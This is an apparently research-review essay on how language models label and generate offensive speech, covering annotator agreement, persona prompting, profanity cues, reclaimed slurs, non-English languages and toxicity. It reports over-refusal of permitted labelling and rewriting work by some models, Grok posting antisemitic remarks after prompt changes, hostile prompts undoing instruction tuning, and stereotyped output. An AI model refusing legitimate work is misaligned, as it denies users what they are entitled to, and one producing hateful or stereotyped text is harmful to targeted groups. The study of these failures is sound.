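- Annotator sensitivity is the person's rank among those who labelled the same text, from least to most offended.
- Group agreement is the closeness of the person's label to the average for their gender or ethnic group.

The new regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.213. Models matched annotators less often on difficult texts, and more often when the annotator was sensitive or close to the group's average. Based on the coefficients, if the chance of a match were 60%, making the text two standard deviations more difficult would lower it to about 21%, while replacing a White annotator with a Black one would instead lower it to about 57%.

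These factors can make a model appear to favour a group that received easier texts or included a few strict people. But the increase in pseudo-R² overstates how much they explain, because the second regression also included the annotator's own label, which had the largest coefficient. Some of the effect of difficulty also follows almost by definition, since if five annotators give five different answers, a single label can match at most one of them. The Black–White difference remained after all these adjustments, so it is unlikely to be due only to the texts each group received.

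In the published version, Alipour and colleagues (2025) added Solar, a small open model whose weaker results widened the range of correlations to 0.2–0.8. Three more models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced similar patterns on two of the datasets.

Occhipinti and colleagues later tested 23 openly available models from five families, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. Most matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and all matched college-educated annotators best. How closely the models matched men and women differed by less than 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The racial gap has therefore appeared in newer models too, but the offensiveness ratings again came from POPQUORN, so the study did not test whether the gap holds with other annotators.

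Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Among Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally agreed better with annotators. But *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found that their judgements were unstable and larger models were not reliably better. Agreement scores also depend on the prompt. Reiter and colleagues' 12 designs differed only in routine choices, such as whether a model judged one tweet or six at a time and whether it also gave a confidence score.

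### Predicting individual annotators

A model that agrees with people's average judgement may still be bad at predicting what a particular person will find offensive. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to make such predictions on five datasets with 2,614 annotators. One version received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an identification number in place of those details.

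The demographic details improved predictions for new texts rated by annotators the model had seen in training, and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Neither made a meaningful difference for new annotators, whether or not the model had seen the texts. The details had helped mainly with people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number does. The model had apparently learned how these individuals rated texts, and very little about how women, Asian people or graduates rate them in general.

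A platform could therefore predict a user's judgements only after collecting some of that user's ratings, and even then its predictions would be more accurate for some people than for others. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that algorithms predict dissenters less accurately. They estimated that, on a five-point scale, each standard deviation of extra disagreement with other annotators would add about 0.4 to the average squared error.

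Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted how much annotators would disagree about offensive, hateful and toxic language. Their predictions correlated moderately with the actual disagreement, but models often underestimated how opposed people's opinions were on the most polarising texts.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

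Researchers often lack past ratings from the people whose views they want. An easy alternative, called sociodemographic prompting, is to describe a person in the prompt, for example as a Black woman with liberal views, and ask the model to answer as she would.

Describing a person in the prompt changed little in several experiments. Draetta and colleagues tried every combination of gender, race and political leaning, and their five models gave the same label in more than 95% of cases whatever the description. None of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, found that descriptions improved the classification of hate speech, but the simulated people did not match the real groups they were supposed to represent. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that three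 of their five models agreed best with individual ratings of offensiveness when the prompt contained no description. Race was the only characteristic that helped the other two, and adding many characteristics generally made agreement worse.

Occhipinti and colleagues examined the probabilities that models gave to each rating and found a more worrying effect. Describing the annotator as Black made instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings less similar to those of Black annotators, by 0.074 on the scale from 0 to 1. Equivalent descriptions reduced similarity by 0.035 for women, 0.035 for Asian annotators and 0.087 for Black women. Draetta and colleagues may have seen so little change because the probabilities can shift considerably without changing the final label.

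The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that Black people and women take offence easily. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but describing the annotator as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Descriptions did not have this effect on models without instruction tuning, which suggests that instruction tuning introduced it. Larger models were no better at using the descriptions.

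Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, are more optimistic about estimates for whole populations. They divide a person's judgement into three parts:

judgement = baseline for the text + effect of demographic profile + personal remainder

A description can help a model with the first two parts but not with the third, the personal remainder, which is usually large. In three datasets, two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. When researchers average the judgements of n people, the variance of the personal remainder falls to 1/n of its original value, which makes small demographic effects easier to detect.

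The results fit this account. For nine models that received no extra training, descriptions left balanced accuracy on individual judgements almost unchanged, at about 0.59. But the correlation with the average judgement of all annotators rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when the models also reasoned about how the description might matter. Some of this gain may arise because a model that sees only the post tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its average is close to 0 or 1, whereas varied descriptions can produce an average in between. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the models' direct estimates of the overall share improved too. These averages also combine all the groups, and could hide losses for minorities like those that Occhipinti and colleagues found.

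Amin and colleagues asked their models to estimate what percentage of a group would object, rather than to play one member of it. This worked well for men and women, but errors grew as groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common ones. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse, apparently because the models shifted from estimating how many people would object to applying a rule about what counts as toxic. People were also better than most models at judging which comments non-binary people and men would see differently.

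## What models recognise as offensive and what they miss

In a test published in 2024, Dönmez and colleagues asked sixteen language models whether each of thousands of posts was offensive. Newer models have since replaced all sixteen. The test is still useful because it recorded how often the models failed and what they wrote when they did, and later studies have looked for the same failures in other models.

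### Sixteen models in 2024

The posts came from Social Bias Frames, a corpus built by Sap and colleagues. One set, which Dönmez and colleagues call hate speech, had 4,347 posts, 2,407 of them labelled "offensive". The other set, for testing microaggressions, had 182 posts, 95 of them offensive. Fourteen of the models were openly available, including Llama 2, Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

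Each model judged every post three times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt asked for "yes" or "no", another also asked for a brief explanation, and a third told the model to begin with "Yes, because" or "No, because". Software then searched the replies for phrases such as "the post is not offensive" and counted any reply that gave neither answer, or both, as an error.

A program that always answered "offensive" would have scored an F1 of 0.55 on the larger set and 0.52 on the microaggressions. Most of the models scored below 0.6, little better than that program, and some did worse. GPT-4 had the highest score, about 0.87 on the larger set, and both GPT models scored about 0.83 on the microaggressions. Mistral 7B scored highest among the open models, ahead of Llama 2 70B, which has ten times as many parameters.

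The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' results. The table shows the share of offensive posts in the larger set that each of four such models identified.

| Model | "Yes" or "no" | With an explanation | "Yes, because" or "No, because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 78% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 90% | 89% |

Llama 2 70B found about three quarters of the offensive posts when it had to give a reason. Results from the first prompt alone would have suggested that it could hardly recognise offence.

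Nearly 80% of Llama 2 13B's replies contained no usable answer. It refused about 48% of the time on average, and between 34% and 63% depending on the prompt. In many of these refusals, it treated a question about an offensive post as an offensive request. It also repeated the post or the prompt in about 10% of its replies, and sometimes objected that the post was hypothetical. Its F1 of 0.16 on the larger set is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises offensive posts, since it may be able to recognise them even when it declines to answer. GPT-4 declined to judge only one post, the opening line of a joke about a Black man walking into a bar, correctly replying that the post was incomplete.

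To find out which cues the models relied on, Dönmez and colleagues selected 1,522 posts that contained a word from a list of profanities and, from the remaining posts, 1,043 that contained a word associated with stereotypes. The GPT models labelled profane posts offensive considerably more often than the annotators had and missed some of the offensive posts in the stereotype group. OPT-IML 1.3B, the smallest model, labelled posts offensive almost only when they contained profanity.

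The models' errors correlated with certain words, but these comparisons do not show that the words caused the errors, because profane posts differ from other posts in many ways. The word lists are also crude, since a post can contain a word from the stereotype list without expressing a stereotype.

The scores may be too high. Dönmez and colleagues left out posts that annotators had marked "maybe offensive", which are probably the hardest to judge. Social Bias Frames had also been public for years, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so the GPT models may have been trained on the posts and even the labels, a problem known as contamination. Contamination is unlikely to explain the scores entirely, since a model that had simply memorised the labels would not have made such systematic errors with profanity and stereotypes.

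### What newer models get right

Newer models do much better than most of these sixteen, at least in English. In November 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) compared eight models' judgements with people's on 766 Reddit posts from forums about AI. Three researchers marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the final count was 112 toxic posts. The models received the same definition and rules for borderline cases.

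The table gives results for five of the eight. The counts are approximate, because they are worked out from rounded precision and recall.

| Model | Toxic posts found, out of 112 | Harmless posts flagged, out of 654 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 33 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 88 | 42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 110 | 110 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 43 | 16 | 0.45 |

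GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as a person could be expected to. Before their discussion, pairs of the three researchers had kappas between 0.60 and 0.83 on posts from the more heated forums. The comparison is loose because the model's kappa also covers calmer forums and measures agreement with the settled labels. Contamination is less of a concern than in the 2024 test, since the researchers made the labels for this study. But the models were applying detailed rules to arguments about AI, so the result is little evidence of how they would judge a racist joke without guidance.

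In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) tested whether models take account of who is speaking. The study compared models with 1,854 people in conjoint experiments, which vary several features of an item at random to estimate the effect of each. The models read a hate speech policy and judged simulated social media posts.

*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025), a companion paper with the same number of participants, describes such a task in detail. Each person saw fifteen pairs of posts and chose the one more likely to violate a policy resembling Twitter's. The posts varied in the author's identity, the topic, the number of likes and similar figures, and whether they contained a slur or swearing. These features varied independently, so the researcher could test whether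 the same slur affected people's choices less when the author belonged to the group it names. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with real posts.

Larger and more advanced models took context into account, and their judgements closely matched people's. Some models, particularly smaller ones, still reacted too strongly to the author's demographic group or to particular words. Prompts could make models more sensitive to context but could not remove that sensitivity. Some models also responded strongly to visual cues about the author's identity. A model's choice between two posts shows which one it rates as more offensive but not how strict it is, and correlations have the same limitation.

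The companion paper also found that models reason at greater length about the cases people find difficult. It measured the length of the reasoning that three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) generated before answering. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose; the median for all pairs was 11.2 seconds. The models' reasoning was also much longer on these pairs. Davidson suggests that platforms could use unusually long reasoning as a sign that a person should review a post. This seems sensible, although a model can reason at length about a case that people find difficult and still reach a different verdict from theirs.

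Sensitivity to a speaker's identity can make a model's judgements worse. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, gave four open models identical remarks with different speakers. When the text attributed a remark to a Black speaker, the models were far more likely to call it "very offensive". A speaker's race can change what a reclaimed slur means, but it shouldn't make an ordinary complaint about the weather more offensive. A model therefore has to learn when identity matters. If a developer simply tells it to pay more attention to the speaker, it may misjudge fewer reclaimed slurs but more ordinary remarks.

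### Swearing as a shortcut

The word lists used in 2024 could not show whether swearing caused the models' errors. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) changed only the swearing in each sentence. Their short English test sentences were either hateful or harmless, with or without profanity. Swearing about a late train, for example, is profane but harmless, while "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" is hateful but contains no profanity.

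They then replaced the swear word in some sentences with a blank marker, and in others with a tag showing only that a profanity had been there. They also edited clean sentences by adding a general swear word that insulted nobody in particular. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen 3, along with two moderation tools, Perspective API and Llama Guard 3.

Adding a swear word to harmless sentences made the models much less accurate, because they classified many of them as hateful. Blanking out the swear word in harmless profane sentences raised accuracy, often to nearly perfect. Since only the profanity had changed, these results are good evidence that it triggers false alarms. The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones when a swear word was added, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

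The evidence that models need profanity to recognise hate is weaker. Accuracy on hateful profane sentences fell when Ye and colleagues blanked out the swear words, but this sometimes removed the hateful part of the sentence too. Replacing the swear words with a tag, which still showed that somebody had sworn, caused a much smaller drop. Adding swear words to hateful sentences that had none hardly changed the results.

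When asked to reason first, larger models raised fewer false alarms over added swear words, but smaller models often raised more. The prompt may be part of the reason, since its first step was to check for profanity or offensive language, which could have drawn the models' attention to the swear words that misled them.

Adding or removing profanity changed Llama Guard 3's judgements less than those of the general models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. If they are right, models that learn from web text need not depend on swearing to identify offensive speech, and suitable examples can reduce that dependence.

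Cues other than swearing also mislead models. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. In one of its three English datasets, only about 20% of the refused texts contained swear words. Names of groups can also mislead models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Both models' explanations described derogatory language that was not there. A single meme cannot show how common this error is, but a filter that made it regularly would remove posts by members of a minority for mentioning who they are.

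### Stereotypes, irony and allusion

Models have fewer obvious cues when offensive text contains no rude words. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (2026) divides the judgement of offence into ten attributes and compares small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with human annotators on each. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the annotators' on attributes that describe what a text does, such as whether it insults or humiliates someone. On respect, sentiment and hate speech, which call for an overall evaluation, the models' ratings tended to fall as the annotators' ratings rose.

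The inversion may not reflect real disagreement. If annotators gave high numbers to disrespectful posts and the models gave high numbers to respectful ones, their scores would be opposite even though their judgements matched. Confusion about the direction of the scale could well explain the results for respect and sentiment, but it is a less natural explanation for hate speech. The safer conclusion is that a model's good agreement with annotators about insults does not guarantee good agreement about hate, even on the same posts.

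*ParsHate* (2026) compares explicit and implicit hate more directly, using a collection of Persian posts. It reports that a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for the task had an F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate. On implicit hate, the model's F1 was 0.04 for sarcasm and figurative language, 0.02 for cultural or historical references, and 0.05 for other indirect forms. The model therefore did worst on cultural and historical references, the most common form, which made up 48% of the implicit hate.

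Offensive allusions are difficult to recognise because the offence depends on something outside the text. If a post compares a minority to the villain of a well-known historical episode, a reader who doesn't know the episode will see only a name. Sarcasm leaves traces in the wording, such as exaggeration, but these help little when the irony depends on facts the post doesn't state. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats this as a problem of missing knowledge and investigates using a language model to generate background information that helps classify a post.

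The Persian figures are not a general estimate of how well models detect implicit offence. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on English microaggressions, far above the Persian model's 0.05, though contamination may have helped. The Persian model may also have learned from its extra training that hate usually looks explicit. Still, a developer who saw only the average of 0.84 would have no reason to suspect that the model was missing nearly all of the indirect abuse.

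### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs, which express pride or friendship within a group, from derogatory ones. The study used 300 posts, 100 for each of three English slurs: one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post. The study tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems, with the older Perspective API for comparison.

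The models' agreement with the majority of annotators was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

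WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses, but this is partly a result of the test's design. Chance and Chang counted the guard model's verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory", although the posts were not requests. A platform that used WildGuard to filter posts would still block a great deal of harmless speech, but it would be using the model for a task it was not designed for.

Models and people disagree partly because people disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and found that members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and only 0.06 for the slur against Black people. A model cannot closely match a majority if replacing one or two annotators would often reverse it. The models' agreement with the majority was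 also highest for the slur against women and lowest for the slur against Black people. Chance and Chang treat the low agreement on that last slur as a failure that falls hardest on Black communities. They may be right, but the labels for that slur were also the least stable.

The annotators also had an advantage because Chance and colleagues told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group, information that was apparently missing from the models' basic prompt. GPT-4o looked much more capable in a study where simulated posts carried cues about the author's identity. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier version of Davidson's research, found that it followed people's norms about the use of reclaimed slurs by marginalised groups. Part of the problem with reclaimed slurs is therefore missing information, which a model cannot recover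 by reading the post more skilfully. A platform may not know its users' race or sexuality, and many users would object if it tried to find out.

When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. The models began to repeat words from the definitions whichever verdict they gave, so an explanation that uses a policy's wording is poor evidence that the model applied the policy.

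ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved after researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that did not help the model distinguish between the two. That seems slightly too harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but they are right that the change makes the model more likely to let real abuse through.

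### When moderation systems disagree

Two models can both agree fairly well with people and still flag very different numbers of posts on the same forum. In the Reddit test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini flagged about 220 of the 766 posts and GLM-4-32B about 58, though both were given the same rules. One platform might remove a user's posts while another leaves them all up, merely because the two companies bought different models.

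In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared how seven systems judged 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Which sentences counted as hate speech depended heavily on the system.

A minority of the sentences were neutral or positive. Some of these used a slur to name a group while praising it, for instance by saying that all its members were great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of the praise, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Either policy is defensible, as many people would be offended by the speaker's choice of a slur and others would see clumsy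 goodwill.

The comparison measured how much the systems differed from one another, but it did not use human judgements to show which was closer to people's views. Some inconsistency is harmless, since a forum for children and a forum for comedians should probably not remove the same posts. But these differences come from the vendor's model, when the platform should decide them.

A single model can be inconsistent too. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) had chatbots look for hateful content while playing 400 characters with relatively extreme political positions. The choice of character hardly changed overall accuracy, but it shifted precision and recall in line with the character's ideology, so the chatbots made about as many mistakes, but different ones. A platform that measured only accuracy would miss this change, even though it could affect whose posts are removed.

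### Languages other than English

A model that recognises an insult in English may miss it in another language. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, studied this in Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers. They asked each of five models to label about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in the model's own English translation.

The models changed between 15.9% and 31.6% of their labels. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed at most 18.0%, while Llama 3.1 changed 27.3% and Qwen 2.5 changed 31.6%. The last two were small, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, so they cannot represent open models in general. Kara-Isitt and colleagues also found that GPT-4o called 2.4% of the posts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English, compared with 9.9% for Qwen 2.5.

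Abuse that the model missed in Urdu therefore accounted for only a minority of the changes. The rest included posts that moved between "hateful" and "offensive", and posts that the model flagged only in Urdu. A changed label also doesn't show which label was right, because translation can add or remove rudeness. In a smaller test on 125 posts, three of the models changed between 12.0% and 15.2% of their labels with Google's translations, and between 19.2% and 24.8% with those of NLLB-200, an openly available translation model. Poor translation evidently explains some of the instability, but much of it remained even with Google's better translations.

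The Bangla study by Hasan and colleagues compared models' labels directly with human labels. They collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, with 1,000 each on gender, religion, entertainment, politics and geopolitics. The 17 models had to choose among the labels harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. The researchers also gave the model an identity in the prompt, such as a woman, a Hindu or a politician, to see whether changing it changed the label.

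When annotating Bangla comments, several large models had F1 scores below 0.45 for some of the identities assigned in the prompt. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 of 0.424 and a kappa of 0.421 when the prompt described it as a politician. Its kappa on the English Reddit posts was 0.64, but the two kappas are not comparable. The Bangla test has six overlapping labels, so a model that calls a threat "harmful" instead of "violence" makes an error even though it has recognised that something is wrong. The study shows that models annotate Bangla poorly, but because the labels overlap and there is no matching set of English comments, it does not show how much of the difficulty is due to the language.

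Scoring can also make a language gap look larger than it is. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested Danish with eleven kinds of prompt and counted every reply in the wrong format as "not offensive". These replies made up 21.5% of the answers it scored as "not offensive". Some models with F1 scores near zero had therefore failed to follow the instructions, so their scores do not measure whether they could recognise offensive Danish.

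## Whether recognising offensive speech stops a model from generating it

Dönmez and colleagues tested whether models could identify offensive posts, then drew a conclusion about what the models would write. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what causes models to produce offensive text, since some of the causes have little to do with recognising it.

### Where offensive output comes from

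A pretrained model continues a text as its training data make likely, so prejudice in the data turns up in the continuations. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from Polish texts written before 1918, which makes the effect easy to see. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock hostile figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger, with 349 million, imitated a demographic report and invented the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, within three lines, 82,000 for the whole province. Nobody had trained either model to be hostile. The opening phrase named the topic, so the example doesn't show how often such models would write about Jews in this way unprompted.

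Chat models learn from much more varied text, and the prompt affects which part of it they imitate. Text that opens abusively usually stays abusive, so a model that predicts text well will continue in the same tone. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven openly available models hostile and neutral prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. The table shows their toxicity rates for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two of the models.

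| Model | After hostile prompts | After neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

After neutral prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama generated offensive speech at about an eighth of the pretrained version's rate, but after hostile prompts the figure rose to nearly two thirds. A hostile user could therefore undo much of the effect of the later training.

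Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but they can't be averages, because some are higher than the maximum score for the same model. Earlier researchers who used this pair of measures counted a prompt if at least one of several continuations scored 0.5 or more. If the percentages in the table were calculated the same way, the rate of toxicity for a single continuation is lower than the percentage shown. High scores came mostly from profanity and insults, and less often from attacks on somebody's identity. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current commercial chat models probably have much lower rates.

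A prompt can also assign the model a character. If a novelist asks for a speech in which a bigoted landlord says things the novelist never would, a model that is good at dialogue will write it. The model may do so even if it would label the same speech offensive when asked, since a convincing bigot has to sound offensive. Readers of the novel will probably accept the speech as part of the story, but a user may object if a chatbot stays in character after the scene has ended.

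The company that deploys a model can also influence its tone through standing instructions that users normally don't see. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR, the Guardian and other news organisations reported. xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, which had been active for 16 hours, rather than the underlying language model. The company said a few lines of instructions had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and be engaging.

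If this account is right, Grok could recognise antisemitism as well during those 16 hours as it could the day before, but it produced antisemitic text anyway. However, xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of instructions rather than its model, and outsiders could not rerun the episode. A different model might have ignored the same instructions.

### Stereotypes without slurs

Hostile prompts and careless instructions are visible causes of offensive speech, but a model can also stereotype a group in response to an ordinary request, without using any rude words.

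Gutman and Gilead studied this in *From Myth to Model* (2026), and the Jerusalem Post describes their procedure in *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo list 252 names of Jewish Americans, such as Ethan Katz, and non-Jewish Americans, such as Tyler Johnson, with a man and a woman in each group for every age from 18 to 80. The model then wrote a 100-word biography for each name, in the role of a novelist who chooses names to suit characters. After removing references to religion, the researchers had the model rate each character's personality and social traits.

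Characters with Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less warm and likable. DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model produced the same pattern. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) adds that the models' closest fictional matches for these characters included Sherlock Holmes and Walter White, the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer in the television series *Breaking Bad*.

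The models apparently had no trouble recognising the prejudice behind this pattern. According to Berman Archive's *Documensch Summer Research*, when asked directly, they called the "puppet master", the old image of the clever and powerful Jew who manipulates others, antisemitic. The models seem to have reproduced a prejudice they could recognise, but the case is not clear-cut, because the prejudice appears only when somebody compares many biographies. A single biography of a brilliant, aloof lawyer called Katz would offend hardly anyone, and a model that judged it inoffensive would be right. A model could therefore judge every one of its own texts correctly and still produce the pattern. The models also supplied the ratings themselves, so the study shows which traits they associate with the names, not how human readers would react.

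*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) looked for similar patterns in debates that models wrote in several languages, recording which groups the models cast in modern roles and which in stereotyped ones. In debates about terrorism, Arabs received more than 80% of the stereotyped roles in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. In debates about backwardness, GPT-4o gave Africans 58.4% of these roles in English and DeepSeek gave them 40.4%, against a baseline of 20%. Western groups hardly ever received a stereotyped role.

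The language of the prompt mattered too. On women's rights, Llama 3 cast Arabs in 85.5% of the stereotyped roles in English, but in Hindi it cast Indians in 70.6% of them. A developer who trained the model not to stereotype Arabs in English might not notice what it wrote in Hindi. These percentages do not show how often the models would write such roles in other kinds of text. But Dutta, Fayyazi and Yang (2026) also found antisemitic, Islamophobic and xenophobic biases in an audit of five well-known open models, so the problem is not limited to debates or biographies.

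### The argument from recognition to generation

Spelled out, the argument by Dönmez and colleagues runs like this:

1. A model can avoid offensive speech only if it can tell offensive text from inoffensive text.
2. A model that cannot correctly say whether a text is offensive cannot tell the two apart.
3. Therefore, a model that cannot correctly say whether a text is offensive cannot avoid offensive speech.

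The argument is that a model must recognise offence to avoid it. Dönmez and colleagues don't claim that recognition is enough. But a developer who trains a model to recognise offence in the hope that it will write more politely also needs that recognition to affect what the model writes, and Grok's behaviour is a reason to doubt that it always does.

Their wording is also a little weaker than the third line above. They say we cannot *expect* such a model to avoid offensive speech, which allows that it might do so by luck or for some other reason. This version is more defensible because there are several other reasons a model might avoid offensive speech.

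### Avoiding offence without recognising it

A model can avoid producing offensive speech without being able to recognise it. If a developer filters abuse out of the pretraining data, the model will seldom produce slurs because its training data contained so few, but it may well be worse at recognising abuse than a model trained on a lot of it. Filtering would be less effective against stereotypes, which appear in plenty of polite text.

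Refusing everything also works, though nobody would want to use such a model.

Some models give harmless answers because they don't understand the request. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, gave models harmful requests that made sense only to a reader who combined several images with the text. They then used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to sort the harmless answers by type. The table shows the percentage of each type among three models' harmless answers.

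| Model | Refused and explained the harm | Refused without a reason | Misunderstood the request | Gave a harmless but unhelpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7% | 62.5% | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 9.6% |

Nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's harmless answers were harmless because the model misunderstood the request, but a test that only counted harmful answers would still give it credit for them. GPT-5.1's harmless answers seem to have a better explanation, since it identified what was wrong with the request in most of them. GPT-4o mini is harder to assess because a refusal without a reason might rest on an accurate judgement of the request or on a crude reaction to a word in it. These requests concerned harm in general and relied on images, but lack of ability can also keep a model from producing offensive speech,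 as when a weak model fails to write a demeaning pun because it is bad at puns.

These cases are weak objections to Dönmez and colleagues' argument, which is about general-purpose chat models that people want to use. Such a model has learned from the web and has to answer all sorts of requests. To avoid generating offensive text, it must give offensive continuations a low probability in very different contexts without also suppressing harmless sentences that use similar words. It probably could not do this reliably without distinguishing offensive text from inoffensive text in some way, so the first premise is plausible for models of this kind.

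The second premise is weaker. Native English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", but few can state the rule. A model might likewise favour inoffensive sentences when it writes and still do badly when asked to label a post. The 2024 test results are a reason for caution here, because Llama 2 70B's score depended heavily on the prompt and Llama 2 13B often refused to answer.

A method for detecting harmful requests offers better evidence that a model's behaviour can contain a judgement that it has not stated. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, do not ask the model whether a request is harmful. They compare how probable it finds two sorts of opening for its answer:

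score = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings

For each of eight models, the researchers searched for the refusing openings (such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that") and agreeing openings (such as "Of course, let's work through this step by step") that best separated harmful from harmless requests. A high score suggests that the request is harmful. On five datasets, Qwen 2.5 72B had an average F1 of 0.86 by this method and 0.85 when asked directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were 0.83. The two Qwen 3 models did somewhat better when asked directly.

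For most of these models, then, the tendency to refuse was about as informative about a request as an explicit verdict. Although this result concerns requests rather than offensive posts, it shows why a developer shouldn't conclude from a poor score on a labelling test alone that a model has no grasp of the distinction.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a general-purpose chat model does badly on a fair test of recognising offensive speech, with several prompts and few refusals, people have good reason to doubt that it will avoid producing such speech. That doubt is no longer justified if they find another explanation for the model's politeness, such as carefully filtered training data.

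### What a model could gain by checking its drafts

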